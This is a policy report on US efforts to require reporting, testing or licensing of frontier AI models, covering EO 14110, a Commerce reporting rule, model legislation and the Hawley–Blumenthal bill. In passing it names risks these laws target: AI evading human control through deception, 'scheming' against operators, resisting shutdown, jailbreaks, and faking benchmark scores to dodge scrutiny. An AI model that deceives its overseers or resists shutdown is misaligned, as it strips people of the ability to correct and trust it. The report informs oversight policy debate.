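# AI safety advocacy groups on mandatory federal reporting of frontier AI testing

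## The five groups and the reporting duty of Executive Order 14110

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or finding and exploiting flaws in software. No federal statute in the United States requires companies to report the results to the government. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required this until President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Congress has not replaced it.

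Five advocacy groups have pressed for a legal requirement of this kind. The oldest, the Future of Life Institute, dates from 2014. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024) describes it as a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and credits it with convening the first major conference on AI safety, in Puerto Rico in 2015. Encode began in 2020 as Encode Justice, a youth movement that Sneha Revanur started as a teenager. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit founded in 2022, does both technical research and advocacy, and lobbies through a sister body, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The Center for AI Policy opened in Washington in 2023 to work on federal legislation, and wrote a complete bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to get a government permit. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes itself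 as a nonprofit that advocates for policy in the public interest, focusing on emerging technologies such as AI.

People who argue about laws on AI testing often confuse three requirements. A reporting duty requires a company to give the government information, such as the results of its safety tests, but the company doesn't need approval to proceed. A testing duty requires the company to test its model or submit it to the government or an outside body for testing. A licensing requirement bars the company from training or releasing the model without government permission. Under a reporting duty alone, a company that has never checked whether its model helps with bioweapons can comply by having nothing to report, and a company with alarming results can report them and release the model anyway.

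A group can back any of these strongly or weakly, and its wording is usually the only evidence of how strongly. An organization that drafts a bill is responsible for its details. One that "supports" a rule, or urges Congress to pass it, endorses it. One that "welcomes" a rule as a first step approves of the direction but asks for more. A neutral summary in a newsletter doesn't show a position, and neither does silence, since small groups don't comment on many government documents.

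### What section 4.2 required

In section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023), President Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The term covered models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The models also had to work across many contexts and perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Such tasks included helping non-experts make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if the company released it with safeguards.

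Because a model's abilities cannot be measured before it exists, Biden based the reporting duty on a compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations used in training above which the rule applied. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the threshold was 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and total computing power.

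The order required developers to give the government three kinds of information on an ongoing basis. They had to describe current and planned training, including their protections against sabotage or intrusion. They had to say who owned and held the model's weights (the parameter values needed to run a copy) and how they protected them. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, which means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it behave dangerously or fail, and what they had done to meet safety objectives. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, developers had to disclose any red-teaming they had conducted on biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

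The word "any" is important because Section 4.2 imposed only a duty to report. It did not require developers to run tests, let the government hold up a model whose results looked bad, or tie the reports to a release date. Shepardson (2025), in *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks*, wrote for Reuters that developers had to share results before public release, but the section does not specify that timing.

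Biden had no AI statute on which to base the reporting duty, so he used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president prepare American industry to supply the national defense. The act also lets the government demand information from firms, by regulation or subpoena, to study what that industry can do. Officials therefore had to justify questions about AI safety as questions about defense supply. In the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department argued that makers of aircraft, signals equipment and cybersecurity software were building AI into their products. It said the government needed to know whether the models were reliable enough for uses where an accident could kill someone, whether hostile actors could disable them, and what weapons an adversary might develop with their help. The argument is coherent, but it stretches a law about industrial capacity a long way.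 Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?* reports that some Republicans in Congress attacked the use of the act as a flawed application of the law.

Of the five groups, the Center for AI Safety gave the clearest early assessment of the order. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #25*, published within days of the signing, said that companies would not have to adopt "sufficient or effective safety practices", but that the White House would gain visibility into how they develop models and manage risk. The newsletter expected "meaningful progress" on information-gathering and best practices. After reviewing voluntary company policies and a code of conduct from the G7 governments, it called for binding commitments that would keep companies from releasing unsafe systems. The group approved of the order but made clear that it wanted more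 than disclosure.

The White House (2023) collected more than two dozen favorable reactions from lawmakers, companies, unions and civil society, including one from Senator Richard Blumenthal, who said that Congress must now write such standards into law. None of the five groups appears in the collection, but this is weak evidence about their views on the order because the White House chose whom to quote. The Center for AI Policy, the Future of Life Institute and Encode have no known statements on the order from the time of its signing.

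### The quarterly rule

The department first used its new power on 26 January 2024, when its Bureau of Industry and Security, best known for export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. On 11 September 2024, the bureau proposed a rule to replace the single survey with a standing reporting requirement.

A company would email the bureau on the 15th of each January, April, July and October if it had done, or planned within six months to do, a training run or a cluster purchase above the thresholds. The bureau would send back detailed questions on the subjects listed in the order, plus anything else bearing on safety, reliability or national security. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to fix an incomplete filing and seven days to clear up any follow-up question. After its first report, it would have to report for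 seven more quarters, even if nothing had changed. The answers would be confidential under the Defense Production Act. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) warned its clients that a company that failed to file could face compelled disclosure or criminal prosecution.

The bureau kept the main compute threshold and adjusted the others:

| | Order of October 2023 | Proposed rule of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
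| General training run | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Training mainly on biological sequences | Over 10²³ operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing cluster | 10²⁰ operations per second, links over 100 Gbit/s, one data center | Over 10²⁰ operations per second, links over 300 Gbit/s |

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded these thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold. It estimated that the paperwork would take the whole industry 5,000 hours a year.

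### Support with conditions

The Center for AI Policy supported the rule most firmly. Its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (8 October 2024) supported the reporting requirements outright, praised the process as well designed and endorsed the quarterly schedule. It also accepted computing power as "an interim and evolving threshold". The group suggested only small changes: an encrypted file-sharing platform, a clearer description of the information wanted, and a mention of critical infrastructure in the rule's background.

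More importantly, the Center for AI Policy used its comment to urge Congress to authorize the requirements explicitly, which would have given them a legal basis that no later president could remove alone. Although the group fully endorsed the reporting duty, it warned that reporting requirements "are no guarantee that companies will act responsibly". It argued that companies might still rush out models without enough testing, and that only required safety measures or clearer liability would change their incentives.

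The Future of Life Institute was less enthusiastic about the rule as written and wanted it to go further. Chaudhry, writing for the institute, welcomed the rule as "a promising first step" and then proposed five additions. Most of them address the problem that a company reporting on itself chooses what the government sees. Chaudhry argued that red-teaming reports should come with anonymized profiles of the testers, covering their expertise, experience and financial ties, because a clean result on biological weapons means little if nobody on the team knew biology. The institute also wanted companies to hand over raw data and anomalous results. Developers usually report averages, but for a risk like a biological attack, the rare bad result is the one that matters. Chaudhry also proposed a confidential channel for workers to tell the bureau if the official report left out or misdescribed what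 they had found.

Chaudhry also wanted companies to disclose unforeseen dangerous capabilities within a week of discovering them, since a great deal can happen between quarterly filings. The remaining proposals were for a national registry of large concentrations of AI chips and, later, a way to verify it through the chips themselves, so that officials could compare what developers reported with where the computing power actually was. These proposals would have made the rule much more demanding, but it would still have been a reporting duty, with no requirement to pass a test.

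The institute's larger aim was licensing, and it had said so four months earlier. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had published a "roadmap" that left most of the work on AI legislation to Senate committees. The Future of Life Institute replied with *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024), which asked Congress to require a license before a developer could distribute the most advanced general-purpose systems. The developer would have to prove that its system was safe. Independent auditors, employed or accredited by the government, could prohibit a release, and a new federal authority would oversee the regime. The institute meant it literally when it called the Commerce rule a "first step."

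No comment from the Center for AI Safety or Americans for Responsible Innovation on the rule has been found. Encode's position on it has not been established.

### The objections from industry

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for annual instead of quarterly reports but did not ask the department to drop the duty. It argued that the bureau had not justified the higher frequency and had underestimated the work. The bureau's estimate of 5,000 hours a year comes to 333 hours for each of 15 companies. The Chamber's members thought that too low, because a single report would require work from the people who run the computing infrastructure, the red-teamers, the business staff who forecast demand, and the lawyers. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) made the same complaint. It proposed reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer questions, and asked that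 companies with no new developments be allowed to confirm only that a cluster or model was still in operation.

The Center for AI Policy took the opposite view of the cost, calling it minimal next to the expense of developing large models or running computing clusters. The two sides filed their comments without seeing each other's, so neither answered the other directly, but the arithmetic supports the advocates. Even if the bureau's figure were ten times too low, each company would need about 3,300 hours a year, which is less than two full-time employees. That is a nuisance for a company that can afford 10²⁶ operations of training. The trade bodies had a stronger case when they called the rule vague, for example about whether a cluster already reported had to be reported again, and the Center for AI Policy agreed that the final rule needed clearer wording. CCIA, much like the Center, also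 thought email was not secure enough for such sensitive filings.

The Center for Data Innovation, part of the Washington think tank ITIF, raised a harder objection about the threshold itself. Its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* granted that the government would benefit from knowing more about the industry, but called compute a poor measure of risk. A model trained with enormous computing power might be harmless, while a better one trained with less might be dangerous and escape notice. The center wanted thresholds based on performance, in line with draft guidance from the government's own AI Safety Institute, which recommended judging risk by a model's capabilities.

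The Future of Life Institute had already addressed much of this in June. It argued that training compute had so far been the best objective predictor of a model's capabilities before testing, and that a regulator needs some number to decide which models to examine. A company was supposed to notify the bureau up to six months before a training run, when there is no performance to measure, so a performance threshold could not trigger that notice. It could still cover a finished model that fell below the compute threshold. The institute conceded that any single proxy would miss some dangerous models and invite companies to game it, so it proposed several independent triggers, any one of which would be enough, such as 10²⁵ operations, 100 billion parameters, two trillion tokens (word fragments) of training data, or a given score on a benchmark. The suggested compute threshold is a tenth of the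 one in the order.

This answers the argument for scrapping compute thresholds, but not the argument against relying on them alone, as the bureau proposed to do. Chaudhry observed in October that models were becoming more capable while needing less computing power, and developers have since trained frontier models using fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

The Center for Data Innovation also worried about open-source projects, where contributors work informally and it may be unclear who "owns" the weights. This was mostly a concern about the future, because the bureau had found that only rich technology companies came close to the proposed threshold. The Future of Life Institute would not have supported an exemption for open-source projects. In its June recommendations, it called for advanced models with openly published weights to go through thorough testing in secure environments.

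### The repeal

Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office. He did so in a long list of cancellations titled "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", according to the law-firm alert *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025). Shepardson noted that Republicans had already promised the repeal in their 2024 platform, on the ground that the order hindered innovation.

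The White House gave fuller reasons three days later, with a second order on AI. In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), it accused Biden of imposing "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI" and of burdening companies in ways that would stifle innovation and threaten American leadership. The fact sheet gives no figures and doesn't mention test results or reporting. Section 4.2 applied to at most 15 companies by the government's own count and let all of them proceed as they liked, so calling it "onerous" needs more support than the White House gave.

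The proposed rule stalled at the same time. The Biden administration had never issued a final version, and Trump's general freeze on pending regulations put it on hold until his appointees could review it. Americans for Responsible Innovation thought at the time that it was unlikely to survive in its existing form. It is unclear whether the department ever formally withdrew the rule, but the order it was meant to carry out was no longer in force. Congress had not granted the explicit authorization that the Center for AI Policy had requested just over three months earlier.

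Americans for Responsible Innovation responded to the repeal of Executive Order 14110 the same day. MacKenzie, in *Trump Repeals Biden AI Executive Order*, pointed out that the repeal ended the requirement for frontier developers to share safety test results with the federal government. The group did not condemn this. Its executive director, Eric Gastfriend, spoke of "a strong foundation for Trump to advance American AI policy" and said the effect on federal agencies would depend on the president's next instructions. When Trump issued a new order, Gastfriend called it a placeholder and again offered no criticism, MacKenzie reported in *Trump Issues AI Executive Order*. The group was warmer about what appears to be Trump's order of June 2026, for which Rocco, in *New Executive Order Strengthens AI Oversight and Cybersecurity as Technology Advances*, used the word "applauded".

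In January 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation defended the AI Safety Institute, the small federal office for testing frontier models and developing best practices, but made no similar case for the reporting duty. The institute survived the order's repeal because Biden had not created it through the order. In an explainer published that week, the group warned that simply eliminating the institute would leave a vacuum that would harm both industry and the public. It also noted that it had helped lead a coalition of more than 45 organizations, including Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, that supported giving the institute a statutory basis.

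The Center for AI Safety reported the revocation without comment. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #46* describes the revocation as the new administration's most significant official action on AI so far. Other organizations criticized the repeal openly. The Center for American Progress, for example, published *CAP's Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order* that day. No statement on the repeal from the Center for AI Policy has been found, and it is unclear how the Future of Life Institute and Encode responded.

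## The Center for AI Policy's model law, 2024 and 2025

The Center for AI Policy posted the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) on 11 March 2024 and announced it to the press on 9 April, months before the Commerce Department proposed its quarterly reporting rule in September. The bill was model legislation, a complete draft law for legislators to adopt or borrow from. The Center presented it as a way to carry out one part of a 284-page action plan by the company Gladstone AI, though the group did not agree with everything in the plan.

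In the Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024), executive director Jason Green-Lowe argued that private AI companies "lack the right incentives to address this risk fully" and that leading developers had admitted this. Reporting alone leaves those incentives mostly unchanged, a point the group repeated that October in its comment on the Commerce rule. Its own bill therefore combined reporting with testing and licensing, and set stricter requirements for more dangerous models.

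### What the 2024 bill required

The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz went through the bill clause by clause in *RTFB* (2024). It would create a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, with a head appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. To keep the industry from capturing the agency, its senior officials could not own AI stocks, have worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years, or lobby for three years after leaving. Mowshowitz worried that these rules were too harsh. The agency could hire faster than the government usually does and pay 150% of the normal base salary for many posts.

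The bill sorted models into tiers of concern:

| Tier | Which models | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | No ability likely to pose a major security risk; initially, under 10²⁴ training operations | Nothing |
| Medium concern | A small chance of gaining such an ability; initially, 10²⁴ operations or more | Register a training plan, test monthly, report and stop at 80% on a listed benchmark |
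| High concern | At least one such ability, or abilities at or very near the frontier | Get separate permits for hardware, training, model weights and deployment |
| Extremely high concern | The agency would write a definition within 12 months | Meet deployment rules that the agency would write within 30 months |

The developer of a medium-concern model did not need permission but had to register who was training the model, the purpose, the location, the cloud provider and the maximum computing power. It also had to supply scores on benchmarks (standard tests of a model's abilities) chosen by the agency, which puzzled Mowshowitz because the model would not exist yet. It then had to test the model every month during training.

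Licensing began with high-concern models, and each of the four permits was narrow. A hardware permit covered one collection of equipment, a training permit covered one system with its features declared in advance, a weights permit covered one set of weights, and a deployment permit covered the final version of a model and a specific set of users. A developer that substantially changed any of these had to apply again. Existing systems were exempt, and makers of specialized tools such as fraud detectors or navigation systems could use a fast-track form of less than two pages.

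A developer applying to train a high-concern model would have had to give the government far more information than in a filing under Executive Order 14110. It would have had to state the greatest abilities it intended the model to have, explain why these were safe, and offer a theory predicting how they would develop. It would also have needed a plan in case the predictions failed, including halting the training and telling the government, and a schedule of which officials would learn what during training. Because officials could have compared the predictions with the results, a developer would have found it hard to hide that it did not understand its own model.

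For each application, the agency would pick three reviewers at random, who would decide within 60 days with help from private technical evaluators. The model law called these human reviewers "AI Judges". A panel could approve or refuse the application, ask for revisions, or attach conditions such as outside audits, attempts to break into the developer's systems, limits on computing power or mandatory insurance. A company that lost could appeal to a standing board, which could consider the case afresh, and then to the courts.

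The agency would also track high-performance AI chips. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute think tank, pointed out in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* that anyone who bought, sold or gave away a single covered chip without the right form would commit a crime.

Knowingly making a false statement on a permit application was a felony, as was training a model after a refusal or knowingly breaking a permit's conditions. Mowshowitz gives the prison term for felonies as 10 to 25 years. Knowingly submitting an incomplete or misleading application was only a misdemeanor, with six months to a year in prison, and so was deliberately lowering a model's benchmark score to escape scrutiny. The lighter penalty for lowering the score seems to be a mistake, because developers have the most reason to fake the score, which determines whether they can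 continue with monthly tests or must stop and apply for permits. Mowshowitz thought that faking it should be a felony too.

Developers would owe a duty of care and face strict liability for harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence. The law would make an exception for honest error. The president could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, during which the government could suspend permits, seize model weights or halt all frontier AI work.

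### A model that crosses the 80% line

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is 3% of the threshold in Executive Order 14110, so the company would have had nothing to report under the order. But it is three times the threshold for medium concern in the Center's bill, so the company registers its plan, names 3 × 10²⁴ operations as the maximum, and starts training.

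In the second month, the model scores 74% on one of the listed benchmarks. The company reports the score and continues training. In the third month, after 2 × 10²⁴ operations, the score is 82%. The company must report the result and stop training, because the model has become a high-concern system. It needs a training permit to use the last third of its planned computing power, a hardware permit for the cluster, and a weights permit for the partly trained model it already holds.

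The company writes up its predictions and safety plans and waits up to 60 days for a panel to decide, while the cluster sits idle or does other work. If the panel approves on condition that an outside body audits the model, the company can resume training once it has arranged the audit. If the panel refuses, the company can appeal, but anyone at the company who knowingly resumes training in the meantime risks a felony conviction. When training ends, the company must apply again before releasing the model, this time with evidence that the model behaves as intended under plausible conditions and that the company could shut it down.

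If the score had peaked at 79%, the company could have finished and released the model without a permit, provided the model was not otherwise near the frontier. Any fixed threshold has this effect, which makes the choice of benchmarks very important. The threshold would stop harmless models if the benchmark were too easy and let a dangerous model through if it were too hard.

### The objections

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Prior restraint means a government ban on speech before publication, which American courts very rarely allow. The objection depends on whether training or releasing a model counts as speech. Companies already need federal approval before they sell a new drug or a new type of airliner, and a court that saw a frontier model as a similar product would probably accept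 a permit requirement. A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download has a stronger claim to be speaking, and the bill would have covered such developers too. Mowshowitz replied that critics like Duffield raise false alarms about every bill, which may be true but doesn't settle the legal question. "Abjectly" is too strong, but a challenge from an open-weights developer could have been serious.

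The bill's severability clause, which tells courts what to do if they find part of the law unconstitutional, drew even more scorn. Matt Mittelsteadt, another critic, read it as almost literally declaring AI too scary for the Constitution to apply. The clause warned that even a short gap in enforcement could allow catastrophic harm. It directed courts to keep the rest of the law in force unless that would make major security risks worse, and to amend an invalid provision instead of striking it out, so as to reduce risk "to the maximum extent permitted by the Constitution". Contrary to Mittelsteadt's reading, the drafters plainly accepted the constitutional limit. Mowshowitz defended the clause as good law. Its weak point is that it relies on judges to amend the statute, which American courts generally refuse to do.

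Mowshowitz supported most of the bill and thought it was carefully considered, so his complaints carry more weight than those of people who opposed any such law. He disliked how panels would score applicants on factors that included a company's resources, its reputation and its demonstrated ability to forecast what its models could do. A panel could refuse a company that followed every written rule, and an administration could use that discretion to punish an enemy (he mentioned Elon Musk) or to protect established firms from newcomers. He also saw why the drafters wanted discretion, since a company with good lawyers can satisfy a checklist while ignoring its purpose. He proposed turning more of the factors into firm requirements, so that a company would at least know what it had to do before it spent a fortune on a training run.

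He also thought 10²⁴ operations was too low a threshold for medium concern. It was a hundredth of the executive order's threshold and would have covered many companies that the order did not. But companies that crossed it would only have had to register and run monthly tests, which cost little compared with training. The lower threshold has also held up better, since the order's would miss some recent frontier models.

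Chilson's best point was that the bill would weaken Congress's control over the agency. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can strike down a new federal rule, and the agency may not reissue one that is substantially the same. The bill would have counted a rule as different if it changed one important threshold or consequence by 20%, so the agency could have made that one change and reissued a rule Congress had struck down. Mowshowitz, who defended much of the same section, called this "shenanigans" and wanted the provision removed. Chilson also objected that the agency's head could tighten rules much more easily than loosen them, and that the agency would be funded by its own fees and fines, which would give it a reason to impose more of them.

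Chilson went further in Reason, where he wrote that the bill covered everything from weather forecasting to weapons, that open-source projects would have to verify the identity of all their users, and that the agency's head could shut down the whole frontier AI industry for six months on his own authority. Green-Lowe called the article "deeply misleading" in a letter to the editor. He said that the bill explicitly exempted weather models, that open-source projects would pay no application fees, and that regulators would have to treat them fairly. He also wrote that the emergency powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them.

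Green-Lowe was mostly right about weather forecasting, which was on the bill's list of uses eligible for the fast-track form. The form is a very light burden, though not quite an exemption. His answer on open source addressed fees, but the criticism was about tracking users. The panels were to ask whether a developer could trace how people used its model, prevent dangerous modifications and shut the model down if necessary. Mowshowitz counted eight such considerations for deployment and concluded that a model with openly published weights would fail five of them. The drafters told panels to weigh the benefits of openness and make no automatic decisions, but he could not see how an open-weights model of high concern could honestly pass. He thought this was the correct result. Chilson and Green-Lowe contradict each other on how long the agency could act without the president, but even two months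 is a long time for one official to have the power to close an industry.

Mowshowitz asked someone with experience in politics to read the bill without telling them his opinion. The reader called it "a very good v1", and their main objection was that putting the work inside an existing agency would have been quicker and easier than building a new one.

### The 2025 version

The Center published a second bill, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, three months into Trump's second term. The bill relied more on private auditors and less on a federal bureaucracy than the first, because the group wanted Republicans to find it easier to accept. According to the Center for AI Policy (2025), it exempted developers that spent less than $1 billion on training and those that made narrow AI with limited uses. The company in the example above would have been exempt if that model was its only large project,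 because a run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations costs a tiny fraction of $1 billion.

A developer above the threshold would need an independent audit of its safety claims before it could get a deployment permit. The auditors would have to confirm that its safeguards were adequate to prevent a catastrophe. A new federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing the permit. Green-Lowe described this as "putting a second pair of eyes on the largest AI systems". Some companies already hired outside evaluators voluntarily, but they could restrict what the evaluators saw, rush them, or give them an early version of the model. Companies would have much less room to do that if they needed a satisfactory audit to release a model.

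The Center also replaced its proposed form for every covered chip with reports from wholesalers that sold at least 100 specialized AI chips in a quarter. The largest data centers would have to meet security standards and know who their customers were. The Center kept the liability and emergency provisions, with compensation for innocent parties whom the government harmed in an emergency.

The $1 billion exemption answered the complaint that the law would burden startups and hobbyists. But as training gets cheaper, an exempt company that has spent well under the limit could produce a dangerous model. The head of the new office could update the bill's technical thresholds by regulation, but it is unclear whether that power extended to the dollar figure.

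In its *Model Legislation*, the Center for AI Policy admitted that the bill was "relatively ambitious" compared with what Congress was discussing, but called it roughly the minimum needed for a reasonable chance of survival. The group invited congressional offices to use any part they liked and did not insist on credit.

### Lobbying and closure

No member of Congress is known to have sponsored either version. The Center registered its first lobbyist in December 2023 and had held about 80 meetings on Capitol Hill by the time it announced the first bill. By May 2025 it had held 406, by its own count. It had also publicly endorsed about a dozen bills by then, most of them far more modest than its own. It reported that three congressional offices had accepted its edits to their AI bills, but it would not name the offices, and none of those three bills passed.

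None of the other four groups is known to have endorsed either draft, although the Future of Life Institute separately called for licensing two months after the Center announced the first draft.

The effort ended for lack of money. The Center employed ten people at most and needed about $1.6 million a year. Donors who cared about AI safety supported it readily in 2024, but in 2025 one after another turned it down, and by May it had about $150,000 left, little more than a month's spending. Green-Lowe blamed a quiet fall in the group's reputation among funders, none of whom gave him a specific reason for it. Others who knew the organization cited hasty hiring that had put people in the wrong jobs and donors' preference for research over lobbying.

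The Center for AI Policy stopped most of its work and laid off most of its staff in June 2025, less than two months after it published the second bill. It kept a small reserve to support a network of young activists and to give congressional offices confidential advice on draft laws. It said it would need about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000, to start again. The center had already made these cuts when Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a testing program in the Energy Department later that year.

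## The Hawley–Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act of 2025

Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had first proposed a stricter approach. On 8 September 2023, they announced a framework for a federal AI law, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The outline, which Blumenthal's office published, called for an independent body to license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. To hold a license, a company would need programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants.

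The Center for AI Policy endorsed the framework's main provisions. Its *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) "wholeheartedly" supported licensing models like GPT-4 and asked Congress to make passing the framework a priority. That autumn, Encode (then Encode Justice) and the Future of Life Institute sent congressional leaders a joint letter, *AI Licensing for a Better Future*. It declared "firm support" for a tiered licensing regime similar to the senators', though it did not endorse every item in their outline. The two groups wanted the government to refuse deployment of an advanced system unless its developer could show that it was safe and fair and that its benefits outweighed its risks.

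The Center for AI Safety took no position. Its newsletter *The Landscape of US AI Legislation* summarized the framework and said its details still had to be worked out. Americans for Responsible Innovation has made no known statement on it.

### What the bill would require

Two years later, on 29 September 2025, the senators introduced S. 2938, which is much narrower than the framework. It creates no licensing body and leaves out the framework's provisions on liability, watermarks and children. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) defines an "advanced artificial intelligence system" as any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same number that Biden had used. The definition doesn't mention what the system can do. The Secretary of Energy may propose a different definition, but it takes effect only if a joint resolution approving it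 becomes law, which is about as hard as passing a new bill.

Anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commercial use would have to take part in a new evaluation program at the Department of Energy and give the department whatever materials it requested to run the program. The bill lists the system's underlying code, training data and weights, the software that runs it, and details of its architecture and training. Officials could request the weights themselves under S. 2938, whereas Executive Order 14110 had required only information about them.

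A developer that failed in either duty could not deploy the system. Deployment means giving access to anyone outside the developer's custody, whether by selling the system or publishing it as open source. The fine for a violation is at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum. A company could be fined without releasing anything, since refusing to take part or to hand over materials is also a violation.

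The department would have 90 days to set up the program, but the bill doesn't delay the ban to match. A developer with a model ready in the first weeks would apparently have to take part in a program that didn't exist yet. This looks like a drafting error, which Congress could fix by adding a sentence.

The program would run classified tests to estimate how likely each system was to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", which means deceiving the people who operate the system. It also covers serious damage to civil liberties, competition and labor markets. Red teams would need skills comparable to sophisticated attackers', and their methods would have to be at least as strong as the jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) that the department expected in the real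 world. Where feasible, outside bodies would also do independent assessments. Each developer would get a formal report of the risks found.

Some of the bill's definitions are very broad. Its definition of a loss-of-control scenario covers any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond the scope its designers intended, which chatbots do every day. Officials would have to distinguish ordinary faults from a model's resistance to being shut down, and the bill gives them no guidance on how to do so.

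Within 360 days, the secretary would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight, based on the test results, and update it at least once a year. The recommendation would have to cover standards, certification, licensing requirements and ways to monitor computing hardware. The program would also have to draw up options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, including "potential nationalization", if such a system seemed likely to arise. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. As Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) pointed out, the bill provides no new funding for this work.

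### Whether developers would need approval

The bill requires testing and requires companies to provide information when officials ask for it. It stops short of licensing because release depends on a company's cooperation, not its test results. The bill sets no pass mark and gives the secretary no power to reject a model. A company that cooperated fully could still release its model even if the government reported that it could help terrorists build a weapon.

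Much of the press coverage described the bill as stronger than it is. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) said that a model could not go on the market until it met the bill's "required safety criteria", but the bill contains no such criteria. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) likewise reported that developers would submit their models for "testing and approval before deployment". Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) was more accurate, saying that developers could not deploy until they had complied with the program's requirements.

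Reason quoted Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calling the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The bill sets no pass mark for models, but Ball's objection is still reasonable because the bill doesn't specify when a company has finished taking part. It sets no deadline for the tests and provides no appeal, so a secretary who disliked a model could keep asking for more material while the company waited, or released the model anyway and risked penalties of $1 million or more a day. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model law protected developers better on this point, with both a deadline and a right of appeal. A time limit in S. 2938, after which a cooperating company could release its model, would address most of Ball's objection.

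Reason also argued that developers would spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their products when they could use those resources to keep America ahead, and that Hawley's fears about jobs were overblown. It gave no estimate of the cost. For a company that has handed over its files and is waiting for a report, the main burden would be delay, and its length is impossible to predict because the bill sets no schedule.

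Chemical Facility Security News, in a more careful reading, acknowledged that the bill gives the Energy Department no regulatory authority over developers. But it argued that compulsory disclosure backed by fines amounts to a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation. The sponsors are fairly open about wanting the program to produce the evidence for a permanent system, and they tell the department to consider licensing when it designs one.

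### The security of weights and code

A developer's weights are the most valuable thing it could be required to submit. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and can usually remove its safeguards with a little more training. The bill does not specify how the department must store submitted weights or code, who may see them, or when it must delete them. No critic of the bill is known to have raised this omission in print, which is surprising given the complaints a year earlier about emailing far less sensitive quarterly reports to the Commerce Department.

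The Energy Department runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories and has long experience of keeping secrets, the tests would be classified, and existing federal law punishes officials who disclose trade secrets. But punishing someone after a leak would do little good if a foreign intelligence service already had the weights. Storing the weights of several leading models in one place would also make that place an obvious target. The bill lets the secretary request weights but doesn't require the department to take copies, so its staff could test a model on the developer's own computers, and Congress could make that the default.

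### MIRI's assessment

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works to prevent the premature development of superhuman AI, is outside the five groups but published one of the fullest assessments of the bill. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), written by a member of MIRI's governance team in a personal capacity, called the bill "an exciting step" with a handful of small problems. The assessment praised the requirement to disclose before deployment, because the government would learn essentially everything about a system and how the company had made it. It also praised the focus on the worst outcomes, including superintelligence, the deadline for a permanent plan, and the precedent for imposing costs on AI development when necessary, "even small ones". Reason disliked the bill because of much the same precedent.

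MIRI's writer found two gaps in the bill. Because a system built abroad could be just as dangerous, the writer argued that the permanent plan should have to explain how the United States would get assurance about AI development in other countries, probably through agreements that each side could verify. The writer also noted that the bill requires no disclosure before training starts or before a company uses a model internally, although a sufficiently capable system could do harm at either stage.

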